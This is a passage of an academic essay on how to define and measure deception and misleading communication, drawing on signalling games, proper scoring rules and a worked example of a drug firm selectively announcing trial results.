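This second way of signalling gives every female the maximum payoff of 10, so none of them has a reason to change. Fallis and Lewis therefore call the amphibious female's use of A deceptive as well as misleading. The benefit explains why senders keep misleading receivers, and so distinguishes deception from accident. Skyrms also requires that deception leave the receiver worse off. Fallis and Lewis drop this requirement, which would rule out white lies told for the listener's good.

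They also dispute how Skyrms measures the benefit. In one of their games, a sender gains 4 by misleading the receiver and would gain 0 if he knew the truth, so Skyrms would count her as benefiting. But she could have gained 12 by sending a different signal that left the receiver's probabilities unchanged, so she may have misled him only by mistake. In another game, a sender has only two signals and gains 5 from the misleading one and 2 from the other. Natural selection would make the misleading signal more common, but Skyrms's definition would not count it as deceptive, because she would gain 10 if the receiver knew the truth.

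Godfrey-Smith defines deception without mentioning accuracy. He starts from cases such as a male vervet monkey giving false alarm calls to keep a rival away. Monkeys respond to the call because other uses of it are worth responding to, and false calls would undermine this arrangement if they became common enough. Godfrey-Smith calls such uses non-maintaining, and holds that they are the deceptive ones. In the original mating game, by contrast, each use of signal A supports the arrangement as much as any other. Godfrey-Smith writes that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth", and signal A amounts to a true statement that the female is terrestrial or amphibious.

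To test this definition, Fallis and Lewis ask what would happen if females of one type sent a given signal more often. If the male would at some point do better to respond differently, the use is non-maintaining. In the inconsistent version of the mating game, amphibious females could send the misleading signal A every time and males would still do best on the beach, so this use is deceptive but maintaining. When the same females send B, the male's probability for the truth rises from 1/3 to 7/9, so he is better informed. But if they sent B more than eight times in nine, males who received it would switch to the water, so this use is non-maintaining even though it doesn't mislead. How often senders can use a signal before receivers change their response depends on the receiver's payoffs, which can be insensitive to quite large errors in his beliefs.

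McWhirter, in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication* and again in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), compares the individual sender with the population of senders. The receiver knows how senders use a signal on average but not how this sender uses it, so a sender who departs from the average can exploit him. She misuses the signal if the receiver, by treating her as an average sender, assigns too little probability to the true state and too much to some false one. For example, people who say "I love you" without meaning it misuse the phrase, since most people who say it mean it. McWhirter counts misuse as deception when it also satisfies Skyrms's conditions on benefit.

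Fallis and Lewis reply that deception does not require misuse. If all the females in the mating game signal in the same inconsistent way, none of them departs from the average, but some of their signals still mislead. Misuse does not always mislead either. Suppose a signal from an average sender moves the receiver's probabilities for three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but a rogue sender always sends it in the first two states and never in the third. If the receiver knew who she was, he would move to (1/2, 1/2, 0). He doesn't, so when she sends the signal in the first state, he gives too little probability to that state and too much to the third, which makes the signal a misuse. But he is still closer to the truth than he was before the signal.

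McWhirter's condition detects any gap that remains between what the receiver believes after the message and what he would believe if he knew the sender's habits. The accuracy test checks whether the message widened the gap. The drug company that ran only three trials was in this rogue's position when the doctor suspected it of hiding failures.

### Universal deception

Skyrms used his definition to argue against Kant, who held that lying would defeat itself if everyone lied whenever it was to their advantage. Other philosophers had already replied that universal deception involves no logical contradiction. Skyrms claimed that it could also be an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy alone, so evolution could sustain it. His example was a modified mating game in which every signal rules out one false state and makes another false state more probable.

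On the accuracy test, nobody in this example is misled. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, argues that the receivers merely end up less well informed than they could have been, which Kant would not have called deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan endorsed a wider sense of the word, in which someone can deceive another person without leaving them worse informed than before. Fallis accepts that Skyrms has shown universal deception to be possible in this sense. The disagreement is partly about the baseline, since each receiver is better off than with no signal and worse off than with full disclosure.

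Under a proper scoring rule, the signals cannot all be misleading if receivers' probabilities match the senders' actual habits, as they do in these games. A receiver scored by such a rule never expects new evidence to raise his penalty. When his probabilities match the real frequencies, the penalty he expects equals the average penalty over all encounters, so the signals cannot raise that average. If every signal misled, the average would rise. In the inconsistent version of the mating game, the females mislead males in 4 of 27 encounters, but the other 23 lower the total penalty by more than those 4 raise it. The result does not apply to receivers who misunderstand the senders, such as the doctor who took three trials at face value.

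McWhirter also claims, against Kant, that universal deception is possible in equilibrium under McWhirter's own definition. This is compatible with the result about scoring rules, because misuse can leave a receiver better informed than he was before the message. Both claims against Kant therefore rely on a definition of deception that does not require the receiver's beliefs to become less accurate.

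### Cooperative signals that mislead

At least one objection to Skyrms also applies to the accuracy test. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that functional theories, which define deception as misleading a receiver to the sender's benefit, also count fair and cooperative signalling as deceptive. He treats sender and receiver as two engineers who jointly build a channel from states to acts, each with their own standard of how well it works. He converts payoffs to a distortion scale, where 0 is the best payoff in the game and 1 is the worst.

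In the original mating game, where terrestrial and amphibious females share signal A, females have an average distortion of 0 and males 0.133. In a second equilibrium, which favours the males, terrestrial females send one signal and the other two types share another, so the males always mate where they do best. The males' distortion is then 0 and the females' is 0.533. Martínez sees the two cases as mirror images, and argues that if the females manipulate the males in the first, the males must be manipulating the females in the second. By Skyrms's test, both equilibria also contain misinformation. By the accuracy test, nobody is misled in either, because every signal only rules out false states.

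The difficulty arises with the compromise halfway between the two equilibria, which leaves the females at 0.267 and the males at 0.067. No other arrangement would improve one side's result without worsening the other's, and each side gives up half of the difference between its results in the two equilibria. One way to reach this compromise is to use a separate signal for each location. Terrestrial females send the land signal 30% of the time and the beach signal 70%, amphibious females send the water signal 70% of the time and the beach signal 30%, and aquatic females always send the water signal. When an amphibious female sends the beach signal, the male's probabilities that she is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. His probability for the true type has fallen from 0.333 to 0.3, and Martínez calculates that his beliefs become less accurate under the log, Brier and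 spherical scores. The female also benefits, so the signal is deceptive by both Skyrms's definition and the corrected one, even though a neutral designer might have chosen the arrangement because it is fair.

Martínez accepts that misleading someone for one's own benefit is an important part of what people mean by deception. But he rejects calling the result manipulation because of a single signal, when that signal is only one part of a channel that serves both sides. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, a forum reply to his paper, still allows individual signals to be called deceptive. It distinguishes maps drawn to reflect the features of the world that matter for decisions from maps drawn to control other people's decisions.

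The objection is stronger against the word "deceptive" than against "misleading". A male who receives the beach signal from an amphibious female has less accurate beliefs than before, however fair the arrangement. By the log score this happens in one encounter in ten, and the signals reduce the males' average penalty from 1.099 to 0.588. Martínez also points out that in a channel of this kind, the sender can always reveal everything instead and leave the mixing to the receiver. The females would then always show their type, and a male who met an amphibious female would choose the water 70% of the time and the beach 30%. Each type of female would mate in the same places as often as before, and all the payoffs would be the same, but nobody would be misled. Two arrangements can therefore be equally fair but differ in how much they mislead.

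A harder point to answer, also from Martínez, is that misleadingness as Skyrms or Fallis and Lewis define it depends only on the probabilities of the states, not on the payoffs. In the equilibrium that favours the males, a male often cannot tell whether a female is amphibious or aquatic, but he loses nothing, because the water is best for him either way. The usual scoring rules still penalize this uncertainty as much as they would if it made him miss a mate.

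### Signals with false content

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, conclude that no purely informational account of deception can work. They require that a deceptive trait have the function of giving the receiver a representation with false content. One of their examples is the monarch butterfly, which resembles the viceroy and, like it, tastes unpleasant. A bird that sees a monarch's wings becomes more confident that it is seeing a viceroy, which is false, so the wings count as misinformation by Skyrms's test. Artiga and Paternotte say that the monarch only hides part of the truth. The accuracy test gives the same result, provided that the bird has done no more than rule out everything except monarchs and viceroys.

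Some other objections to theories based on signalling games do not affect an accuracy measure either. A stick insect sends no signal, but an investigator can still compare a predator's beliefs before and after it sees the insect. A speaker who knows that his listener distrusts him can truthfully say that a road is dangerous so that she will think it is safe, and an accuracy measure still counts her error.

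Mimicry is more of a problem for the accuracy test, which seems too lenient here. Suppose a predatory firefly copies another species' mating signal. A male who has adapted to such mimics correctly learns that he is facing either a mate or a mimic, so by this test he has not been misled. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that conclusion, but in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) they offer a new account of what signals mean, on which the mimic does mislead him.

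Requiring false content is also hard to apply when beliefs come in degrees. Artiga and Paternotte acknowledge that a false weather forecast may only make someone more confident of something she already believed, and suggest that raising the probability of a false representation might be enough for deception. Without a further restriction, that would bring back the problem with the shell game, where finding one cup empty raises the probability assigned to another cup that is also empty.

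## Should beliefs be compared with the truth, the speaker's view or what all the evidence supports?

In a signalling game, the sender knows the true state. The sender's beliefs and the credences that the evidence supports therefore both match the truth, so it does not matter which of the three is the benchmark. Sobel also assumes this in his basic model and relaxes the assumption only at the end. Outside such models, speakers are often unsure of the facts or wrong about them. The drug firm does not know whether its drug works, and its press officer may not know about all ten trials.

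The firm's announcement lowers the doctor's log-score penalty by 0.575 if the drug works and raises it by 1.504 if it does not. Changing the benchmark changes only how much weight each of these two numbers gets.

| Benchmark | Probability that the drug works | Added gap |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, if the drug works | 1 | −0.575 |
| The truth, if it does not | 0 | 1.504 |
| The beliefs of a press officer who has seen only the three successes | 0.889 | −0.344 |
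| The beliefs of a manager who has read all ten trials | 0.137 | 1.219 |
| The full-information posterior | 0.137 | 1.219 |

The announcement misleads the doctor by any benchmark below 0.723 and improves her beliefs by any benchmark above it.

### The truth

When people call a belief accurate, they usually mean that it is close to the truth. Comparing beliefs with the truth also doesn't require choosing a prior (a credence before seeing the evidence) or deciding what counts as evidence, so anyone can calculate the score once the facts are known.

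The main difficulty with using the truth as the benchmark is that the verdict depends on luck. If the drug works, the selective announcement, which hid seven failures, cut the doctor's log penalty from 0.693 to 0.118, so it did not mislead her. Publishing all ten trials would have lowered her credence to 0.137 and raised her penalty to 1.986, so it would have misled her. If the drug does not work, both verdicts are reversed, although the firm, its evidence and the doctor are the same. Until somebody finds out whether the drug works, nobody can tell which verdicts are right.

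Luck matters less when results are averaged over many cases. Across many drugs with this trial record, the added gap measured against the truth would average 1.219, the same as the added gap measured against the full-information posterior. The truth is therefore a reasonable benchmark for judging a general practice, such as reporting only successes, but a poor one for judging a single announcement.

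Sobel discusses a sender in a similar position to the firm. There are three possible states, and she learns only that the state is 1 or 2, but she announces that it is 1 or 3. He allows that one could judge her statement by the actual state, which makes it true in state 1 and a lie in state 2, or by what she observed, which makes it a lie either way. The same choice arises in scoring the beliefs of a hearer who starts with a credence of 1/3 in each state and believes her. His Brier penalty falls from 0.667 to 0.5 if the state is 1, and rises to 1.5 if it is 2. If states 1 and 2 are equally likely given what she observed, his expected penalty rises to 1, so judged by her evidence, she misled him even if the state turns out to be 1.

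### The speaker's beliefs

Another way to remove luck is to judge the message by what the speaker expected it to do. On one criterion, a statement deceives if the speaker expects it to leave the hearer more surprised by the truth, where surprise is the hearer's log penalty. The speaker calculates the expected surprise from her own credences about the facts and predictions of how the hearer will respond.

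A manager who has read all ten trials, and knows that the doctor will take three successes at face value, expects her surprise to rise from 0.693 to 1.912. By this criterion he deceives her. The criterion requires only that he expects her to be wrong, not that he wants her to be. It can therefore apply to any system that models both the world and its hearers and chooses messages accordingly, even if it has no recognizable intentions.

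Comparing the hearer's credences directly with the speaker's might seem simpler. A statement would then deceive if the speaker expects it to increase the KL divergence between them. This criterion agrees with the one based on expected surprise as long as the speaker thinks the hearer's response does not depend on facts that the speaker does not know. The divergence is then the expected surprise minus the entropy of the speaker's credences, and the message does not change that entropy.

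Measuring the hearer's divergence from the speaker's credences and measuring the hearer's surprise at the truth give different results when the hearer can learn something from the message that the speaker could not. Suppose that a patient and a cardiologist both think two heart conditions are equally likely. The patient expects that when he describes his symptoms, the cardiologist will become 90% confident in one of the conditions, and will choose the right one nine times in ten. The expected divergence from the patient's credences rises from 0 to 0.511, so honestly describing his symptoms would count as deception. The expected surprise falls from 0.693 to 0.325, which is a more sensible result. The measure should therefore depend on how accurate the speaker expects the hearer's beliefs to become, which can differ greatly from how closely they match the speaker's own.

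Judging a message by the speaker's own beliefs clears speakers who are sincere but mistaken. Suppose a filing error convinces the press officer that all ten trials succeeded, and he announces this. He and the doctor both reach a credence of 0.999 that the drug works. He expects her penalty to fall from 0.693 to 0.008, so by this criterion he has not deceived her. Given the actual trial results, her expected penalty has risen to 5.98, which makes his honest mistake over four times as misleading as the firm's selective announcement. The criterion is therefore useful for deciding whether the press officer was dishonest, but not for measuring how his announcement affected the accuracy of the doctor's beliefs.

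The criterion also applies to people who try to mislead and fail. The prisoner in Sartre's story expected to send his captors to the wrong place, so he deceived them by this standard, although they ended up with a true belief. *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication* (Braghieri, 2023) separates the attempt from the result. In this account, a sender who knows the true state intends to deceive if she expects her message to lower the receiver's probability for that state, and she succeeds only if the receiver interprets the message as she expected.

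A worse problem is that the speaker's ignorance can excuse too much. If the firm shows its press officer only the three successful trials, he will expect the announcement to lower the doctor's penalty from 0.693 to 0.349. Judged by his own beliefs, he deceives nobody, and the managers who kept the other files from him made no statement. To avoid this result, an investigator would have to treat the whole firm as the speaker and decide what the firm believes. Sobel defines lying by the sender's beliefs but accepts that anyone enforcing laws against it would want an objective standard.

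Some definitions use more than one benchmark. The essay *on lies and liars* defines a lie as "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong either about the world or about what the speaker believes. A sales representative might recommend a drug he privately thinks is worthless, when the evidence actually supports a credence of 0.889. If the doctor believes him and moves from 0.5 to 0.889, she becomes more accurate about the drug but less accurate about his opinion of it. He has lied by this definition, but a measure that scores only her credence about the drug would not detect the lie.

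### The full-information posterior

The full-information posterior doesn't depend on how the facts turn out or on what the speaker thinks. The ten trials support a credence of 0.137 whether or not the drug works. The selective announcement has an added gap of 1.219 from that credence in both cases, whether it comes from a dishonest manager or an uninformed press officer. An investigator with access to the trials can calculate this gap on the day of the announcement.

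But she first has to decide what counts as full information. If it means all the evidence the speaker has, the firm's benchmark is 0.137. This is the natural choice for finding out what a speaker withheld, because speakers cannot disclose evidence they do not have. But it favors careless firms over careful ones, since a firm that stopped after three successful trials would have nothing to withhold.

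If full information means the public record, the result depends on what the firm has published. If it has published only the three successes, the record supports 0.889 and the announcement leaves no gap. The firm would pass the test because it had suppressed the evidence against it. The public record is a better benchmark for a journalist who has no private files and reports selectively from published trials.

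The investigator could also combine the file and the record. Suppose university researchers have published five more trials of the drug, all successful, which neither the firm nor the doctor has read. Together, the fifteen trials support a credence of 0.836. The doctor's 0.889 is closer to this than her original 0.5 was, and the added gap is −0.234. On the combined evidence, the announcement improved her beliefs, even though the firm hid seven failures and knew of nothing that outweighed them.

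Full information could include everything that anyone could find out. A sufficiently large trial would almost settle whether the drug works, so the benchmark would be close to 1 or 0 and nearly the same as the truth. The problem of luck would then return. The full-information posterior avoids that problem only because it excludes some of the evidence that people could find.

The evidence to compare beliefs with also depends on the date. Suppose the firm's three successful trials finished first, and it announced them before running the other seven. Its file at the time supported 0.889, so the announcement misled nobody. Once the other seven had failed, the file supported 0.137. If the firm leaves the old announcement on its website, a doctor who reads it after those failures will be just as wrong as one who reads a deliberately selective report. An investigator should use the earlier file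 to judge the original decision to publish, and the later file to judge the effect on later readers.

### Whose prior?

Even people who agree on what the evidence is can draw different conclusions from it, because they start from different credences.

| Credence before the trials | After the three successes alone | After all ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.137 |
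| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.751 |

The three successes multiply everybody's odds by 8, and the ten trials together multiply them by 0.159. The selective announcement therefore leaves everybody's odds about 50 times higher than the full evidence supports. But the investigator needs a prior to turn those odds into credences, and a mistake about the prior can reverse the verdict.

A sceptical doctor who starts at 0.1 should end at 0.017 if the firm publishes everything. If the investigator instead compares her with 0.137, the right benchmark for somebody who started at 0.5, full publication counts as misleading. It has an added gap of 0.165, because the doctor was close to 0.137 before she read the trials and is further from it afterwards. Calculating the benchmark from her own prior avoids this mistake, because full publication then leaves no gap.

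A drawback of using the receiver's own prior is that the benchmark inherits any unreasonable beliefs she started with. A doctor who starts with a credence of 0.99 that a drug works, perhaps because a friend invented it, should still have a credence of 0.940 after updating on all ten trials. If a colleague then persuaded her to lower it to 0.137, the colleague would count as misleading her, with an added gap of 1.65. This would be true even if only half of all such drugs work, in which case an impartial reader of the trials should have a credence of 0.137.

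The alternative is to use someone else's prior. When sender and receiver have different priors, Sobel judges deception from the sender's perspective. But that favours enthusiastic senders. A manager with a prior of 0.95 would still have a credence of 0.751 after reading all ten trials, above the dividing line of 0.723. He could hide the seven failures and sincerely expect the doctor who began at 0.5 to become more accurate.

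Braghieri compares receivers' beliefs with the "true probabilities" of the states, and offers two interpretations for readers uncomfortable with that phrase. The probabilities can be frequencies estimated from many similar cases, or the beliefs of a third party who updates by Bayes's theorem. For the drug, an investigator might use the proportion of comparable drugs that worked. She would still have to decide which drugs are comparable, but neither the firm nor the doctor could influence the result by refusing to change their minds.

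The choice of prior matters most when the evidence is limited or mixed, and less as evidence accumulates. If the firm had run a hundred trials and thirty had succeeded, people who started with credences of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95 should all end below one in a million.

### When complete evidence points the wrong way

A firm that publishes everything can still leave its readers further from the truth. Suppose it reports all ten trials of a drug to a doctor whose credence that the drug works is 0.5. If the drug works, each trial has a 0.6 probability of success, but there is a 17% chance that four or fewer will succeed, and the doctor would then correctly lower her credence. If the drug does not work, there is a 15% chance that at least five will succeed, and she would correctly raise it. If beliefs are compared with the truth, roughly one in six of these complete and honest reports would be misleading.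 None would be if the benchmark were the full-information posterior, because the doctor believes what the evidence supports.

The same problem appears in criminal investigations. *Formalizing Deception* discusses a criterion that classifies an observation as deceptive only by its effect on the investigator's decision. Suppose Bob is innocent but was the last person seen with the victim. If he admits this, the admission may count as deceptive because it makes him look guilty. *Formalizing Deception* calls such facts "inconvenient truths" and adds that Bob might lie and give a more convincing alibi than the real one. If the lie succeeded, the investigator's belief about Bob's guilt would be closer to the truth.

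Bob's case also shows a problem with treating the speaker's file as full information. Bob remembers what he did that night, so his evidence includes the fact that he is innocent. If full information includes his memory, the benchmark is the truth, and his honest admission misleads the investigator. To avoid this, the benchmark would have to be limited to evidence that other people can check, such as the sighting, phone records and fingerprints. A false alibi that concealed the sighting would then be misleading even though Bob is innocent. The drug firm's file doesn't have this problem, because anyone can read a trial report.

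When the benchmark is the full-information posterior, the same reports can also count as misleading on their own but not when combined with the rest of the evidence. Reports of the three successes alone would mislead the doctor who started at 0.5, but she would reach the benchmark if she also read reports of the seven failures. When evidence comes out in instalments, an investigator therefore has to decide whether to score the receiver after each one or only at the end.

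### What a receiver extracts from a message she misunderstands

The three benchmarks measure how far the doctor's beliefs are from what they should be, but not what causes the gap. The announcement omits evidence, and the doctor also misunderstands it by assuming that the firm ran only three trials. Braghieri offers a way to separate these two causes, using a model of a receiver called a biased decoder. She may have the wrong prior, misunderstand how senders choose their messages or fail to follow Bayes's theorem, and she does not suspect that anything is wrong.

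Braghieri gives the example of a driver looking for the entrance to a German car park. The entrance is on the right in 80% of car parks, but she is British and thinks it is on the right in only 20%. She gains 1 if she chooses the correct gate and 0 otherwise. Without reading the signs, she chooses the left gate and gets 0.2 on average. If she understands German, the signs raise this to 1, a gain of 0.8. A driver with an accurate prior would gain only 0.2 from the same signs, because she would choose the right-hand gate without them and get 0.8 on average. If the British driver thinks that *Ausfahrt*, which means exit, is the word for entrance, she always chooses the wrong gate. The signs are then worth −0.2 to her, although they are clear to anyone who knows German.

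The same approach gives a measure of information. Under the log score, it is the average fall in the receiver's penalty between her prior and her beliefs after the message, calculated using the true probabilities. In other words, it is the average added gap with the sign reversed. Braghieri shows that it has three parts:

information extracted = I + KL(p₀||r) − average of KL(pₛ||qₛ)

Here I is the mutual information, which is how much someone with the right prior who understood the messages perfectly would learn from them on average. The true probabilities before any message are p₀ and the receiver's prior is r, so the second term is her error before any message. After message s, the credences that the message supports are pₛ, and hers are qₛ. The last term is her average error after receiving a message.

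To apply this to the drug, suppose that half of all drugs work, and that every firm runs ten trials, announces three successes if it has at least three, and otherwise says nothing. A doctor who knows this policy and starts at 0.5 should move to 0.615 after an announcement and to 0.031 after silence. On average, she extracts 0.131 nats of information. The original doctor also starts at 0.5, but she moves to 0.889 after an announcement and stays at 0.5 after silence. Her average error is 0.311 nats, so she extracts 0.131 − 0.311 = −0.180 nats. The firms' messages contain information, but on average they leave her beliefs less accurate than before.

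Braghieri also separates what a receiver loses because messages are uninformative from what she loses by misunderstanding them. The doctor's average log penalty is 0.873, counting both the cases where she hears from the firms and those where she doesn't. Of this, 0.311 comes from misunderstanding how firms choose what to announce, and she would eliminate it if she learned their policy. The other 0.562 would remain because the firms reveal so little, and only fuller disclosure could reduce it.

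This measure uses a less demanding benchmark than the full-information posterior. After an announcement, it compares the doctor's belief with 0.615, the belief that the announcement supports given the policy, rather than with the 0.137 that the particular firm's ten trials support. A doctor who reached 0.615 would have interpreted the message perfectly but would still be far from what the firm knew. The benchmark is therefore suited to measuring how well receivers understand a source, whereas the full-information posterior is suited to measuring what one speaker left out.

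Braghieri finds that it is generally safer for a receiver to react too little than too much. If a doctor moved only from 0.5 to 0.55 after an announcement and ignored silence, the firms' messages would never make her worse off on average, whatever decision she faced, because she moves in the right direction and stops before 0.615. The doctor who moves to 0.889 goes too far. Whenever a receiver's beliefs go outside the range that the messages support, there is some decision in which the messages make her worse off. For example, if she should prescribe only drugs with at least a 0.7 probability of working, she will now prescribe drugs that work 61.5% of the time. In experiments that Braghieri cites, people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Weak evidence may therefore be more likely than strong evidence to leave people worse off than if they had heard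 nothing, even when everything they heard is true.

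## Misled compared with silence, or with the best message available?

Whatever the benchmark, how misleading we judge a message to be also depends on the baseline. The baseline could be the receiver's prior (the beliefs she held just before the message) or the beliefs that the best available alternative message would have given her.

These two baselines often give the same result. Announcing three successful trials leaves the doctor further from the benchmark than she was before, and further than full disclosure would have. The baselines give different results for messages that help a little. Suppose the firm instead reports one successful trial and two failures, and the doctor again assumes there were no others. Her credence falls from 0.5 to 0.395, which is closer to the 0.137 that all ten trials support.

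Under the log score, the report reduces her gap from 0.293 to 0.161, but publishing all ten trials would have closed it. The report therefore helps her compared with her prior (an added gap of −0.132) but misleads her compared with the best message (an added gap of 0.161).

### Why compare with other messages?

Sobel counts a message as deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. With only two possibilities, "closer" means a higher credence in the true possibility. The firm does not know the truth, so the full-information posterior has to take the truth's place.

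His main concern is responsibility. A receiver may have inaccurate beliefs that nothing the sender says would change, and the sender is not to blame for those. If we use the prior as the baseline, we may blame the sender anyway. Suppose press conferences impress the doctor so much that her credence rises to 0.7 whenever the firm holds one, whatever it announces. Compared with her prior, the firm misleads her even if it reads out all ten results. By Sobel's definition, no announcement at the press conference deceives her, because no other announcement would have left her beliefs more accurate. But if the firm could have cancelled the event and left her at 0.5, cancelling was one of the available messages, and holding the press conference was deceptive.

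Sobel's other objection is that a prior baseline can leave a speaker with no way to avoid deceiving. Suppose the competitor ran three trials and succeeded in all of them, so the evidence supports a credence of 0.889. A suspicious doctor might lower her credence from 0.5 to 0.4 if it announced the successes, because she would assume it was hiding failures. If it said nothing, she might drop to 0.2, because she would assume it had nothing to announce. The competitor misleads her relative to her prior either way, even though announcing the successes is the best it can do. He concedes that such cases require behaviour outside equilibrium. A doctor who updated consistently could not respond like this, because her possible credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each message is, must average to her prior.

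Both objections are to using the prior as the baseline, and a small change avoids them. An investigator can use the beliefs the doctor would have had if the firm had said nothing, instead of her beliefs before the message. In the press conference example, she would have reached 0.7 anyway, so nothing the firm says there adds to the gap. In the other example, announcing the successes helps her compared with silence. Any speaker who is free to stay silent can also avoid misleading by this standard, because silence adds nothing to the gap.

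Sobel treats silence as one message among others. If the receiver keeps her prior when she hears nothing, then by his definition any message that takes her further from the truth than her prior is deceptive. Silence is also deceptive whenever the sender could have brought her closer. As long as silence is available, every message that misleads compared with silence also misleads compared with the best message. The two baselines therefore give different results only for silence and for messages that improve on it without being the best.

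### Partial disclosure

The report of one success and two failures is in that disputed range. Sobel accepts that partial disclosure is deceptive whenever full disclosure is feasible, and he calls this the one economically relevant case in which a prior baseline would give a different answer. He is referring to games in which a sender can withhold information but cannot make false claims. Partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium in these games, for example when some players do not know that the sender has information to disclose. Receivers who understand this will expect omissions, but by his definition the sender still deceives them.

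There is some legal precedent for this, since the Federal Trade Commission, as Sobel notes, explicitly states in its policy that omitting information may be deceptive. But the Commission also requires a material effect on the consumer, whereas Sobel's definition requires only an effect on beliefs. For example, a doctor who would prescribe the drug only above a credence of 0.6 will not prescribe it at 0.395 or at 0.137, so the firm's partial report deceives her in Sobel's sense without changing what she does.

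The definition is harder to accept when disclosure is expensive. In one of Sobel's examples, the most able job candidates could prove their ability but choose not to pay for the proof, so employers cannot tell them from other candidates. Under the definition, they are deceiving employers because they could have proved their ability, even though employers underrate them as a result. Most people would say that these candidates kept quiet about a strength, perhaps because they were modest or short of money.

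How often Sobel's definition applies depends on which messages are available. Fallis and Lewis point out that a sender in a signalling game often has no signal that reveals the whole truth, and that inventing one would not help, because the receiver would not know what it meant. In the original mating game, an amphibious female who sends signal A leaves the male unsure whether she is amphibious or terrestrial. If she sent B, he would be certain that she was aquatic. A is the best signal she has, so she does not deceive him by Sobel's definition. Fallis and Lewis reach the same conclusion by comparing his beliefs after the signal with his prior.

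Sobel proves a more general result for a model he developed with Vincent Crawford, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs and the sender wants the receiver to choose a higher action than is best for the receiver. Any outcome that can occur in equilibrium can occur without deception. It is enough for receivers to interpret every possible message as equivalent to one that senders already use, because then no message is more informative about the true state than the one the sender chooses. So a sender can be vague and self-interested without counting as deceptive if her audience has no way of understanding anything more precise.

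When the baseline is the best message available, the added gap is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a message helped or did harm. The partial report and the announcement of three successes are both misleading by this measure, with added gaps of 0.161 and 1.512. Compared with the prior, though, the partial report closed 45% of the gap that full disclosure would have closed, while the announcement made that gap about five times as large.

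### Keeping someone in the dark

Many philosophers would say that the firm with the partial report has only kept the doctor in the dark. Fallis and Lewis take this view, following Thomas Carson and James Mahon. They think that withholding part of the truth may be sneaky, but is deceptive only if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs than before, as it sometimes does. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, and discusses preventing people from acquiring true ones separately.

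Chisholm and Feehan take the other side. In their classification, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deception is positive when the victim gains a false belief or keeps one she would otherwise have lost, and negative when she loses a true belief or fails to gain one. Someone who hides a section of the newspaper so that a friend will not learn about a distant earthquake has negatively deceived the friend. Both kinds can also happen by omission, as when an adult does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus. On their widest definition the omission need not be intentional, so a person who never mentions the earthquake may be deceiving everyone around him who has not heard of it.

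The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that ignorance differs from error. Keeping someone from learning the capital of Estonia does not give her a false belief, as convincing her that it is Riga would. Chisholm and Feehan themselves admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

The difference between ignorance and error is clear in the example of Estonia's capital but less clear in the doctor's case. At a credence of 0.395, she does not believe that the drug works, so she has no false belief about it in the ordinary sense. But her credence is nearly three times what the evidence supports. Fallis (2020), in *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, defines keeping someone in the dark as intentionally causing her not to have a true belief, and shows how to extend the definition to credences. He argues that earlier accounts went wrong by focusing on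 means, such as concealing or withholding, rather than on the result. Ignorance and error lie on the same scale when both are expressed in credences. The remaining dispute is whether a speaker has misled the receiver if he could have moved her closer to the benchmark but did not.

Even philosophers on the narrower side cannot rely on the prior alone, because they generally agree that a deceiver can work by making someone persist in a false belief. Suppose the doctor is at 0.889 after the selective announcement and is about to open an envelope containing the seven failed trials. A sales representative tells her that it is only an old invoice, so she throws it away and stays at 0.889. Compared with her prior, the added gap is zero. Without his remark she would have read the trials and fallen to 0.137, so compared with silence the added gap is 1.512. The silence baseline therefore fits their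 view better than the prior does.

Under a prior baseline, a speaker can also get credit for partly undoing damage it caused. Suppose that a week after announcing the three successes, the firm mentions one of the failures. The doctor's credence falls from 0.889 to 0.821, and her gap from 1.512 to 1.109. The second statement helped her relative to her beliefs that week, but the two statements together misled her relative to her beliefs before the campaign, adding 0.816 to her gap. An investigator who scores each message separately should at least check the total, because otherwise a firm could earn credit by exaggerating first and retreating slightly afterwards.

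### Limits of time, length and attention

When a message is compared with its alternatives, a short answer to a complicated question does not count as misleading just because it leaves something out, since the alternatives have to be feasible. Suppose the editor of a medical newsletter has read reports on all ten trials but has room to describe only three. The fair comparison is with the other sets of three she could have chosen. The table assumes that the doctor reading the newsletter takes whichever three trials are described at face value.

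| Trials described | Her credence | Remaining gap | Compared with silence | Compared with the best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 0.889 | 1.512 | 1.219 | 1.510 |
| Two successes, one failure | 0.696 | 0.676 | 0.383 | 0.674 |
| One success, two failures | 0.395 | 0.161 | −0.132 | 0.160 |
| Three failures | 0.157 | 0.002 | −0.292 | 0 |

The best choice is three failures. An editor trying to be fair would probably choose one success and two failures, the closest match to the full record of three successes and seven failures. But three results are weaker evidence than ten in similar proportions, so this choice leaves the doctor too optimistic. Three failures happen to be about as strong evidence as the full record. Under the best-message baseline, the editor who tried to be fair has therefore misled her, even though an editor who hid every success would not have.

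This awkward result depends partly on scoring only the doctor's belief about whether the drug works. A doctor who sees three failures will also think that no trial succeeded, and that error goes unscored. Even under a length limit, a speaker can usually summarize. "Three of ten trials found a benefit" is only two words longer than "three trials found a benefit", and it takes the doctor all the way to 0.137. The newsletter had room for that, so lack of space does not excuse any of the selections in the table. If the limit really did rule out a summary, the silence baseline would give more sensible results, because the representative sample would not count as misleading and the two selections that favour the drug still would.

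The receiver's time also matters. The firm might publish all ten reports in a 900-page file that the doctor will never open. The file leaves her belief at 0.5, so it does no harm compared with silence. Under Sobel's definition, the firm has still deceived her, even though it disclosed everything. The definition compares the beliefs that messages actually produce, and a one-line summary would have produced more accurate ones.

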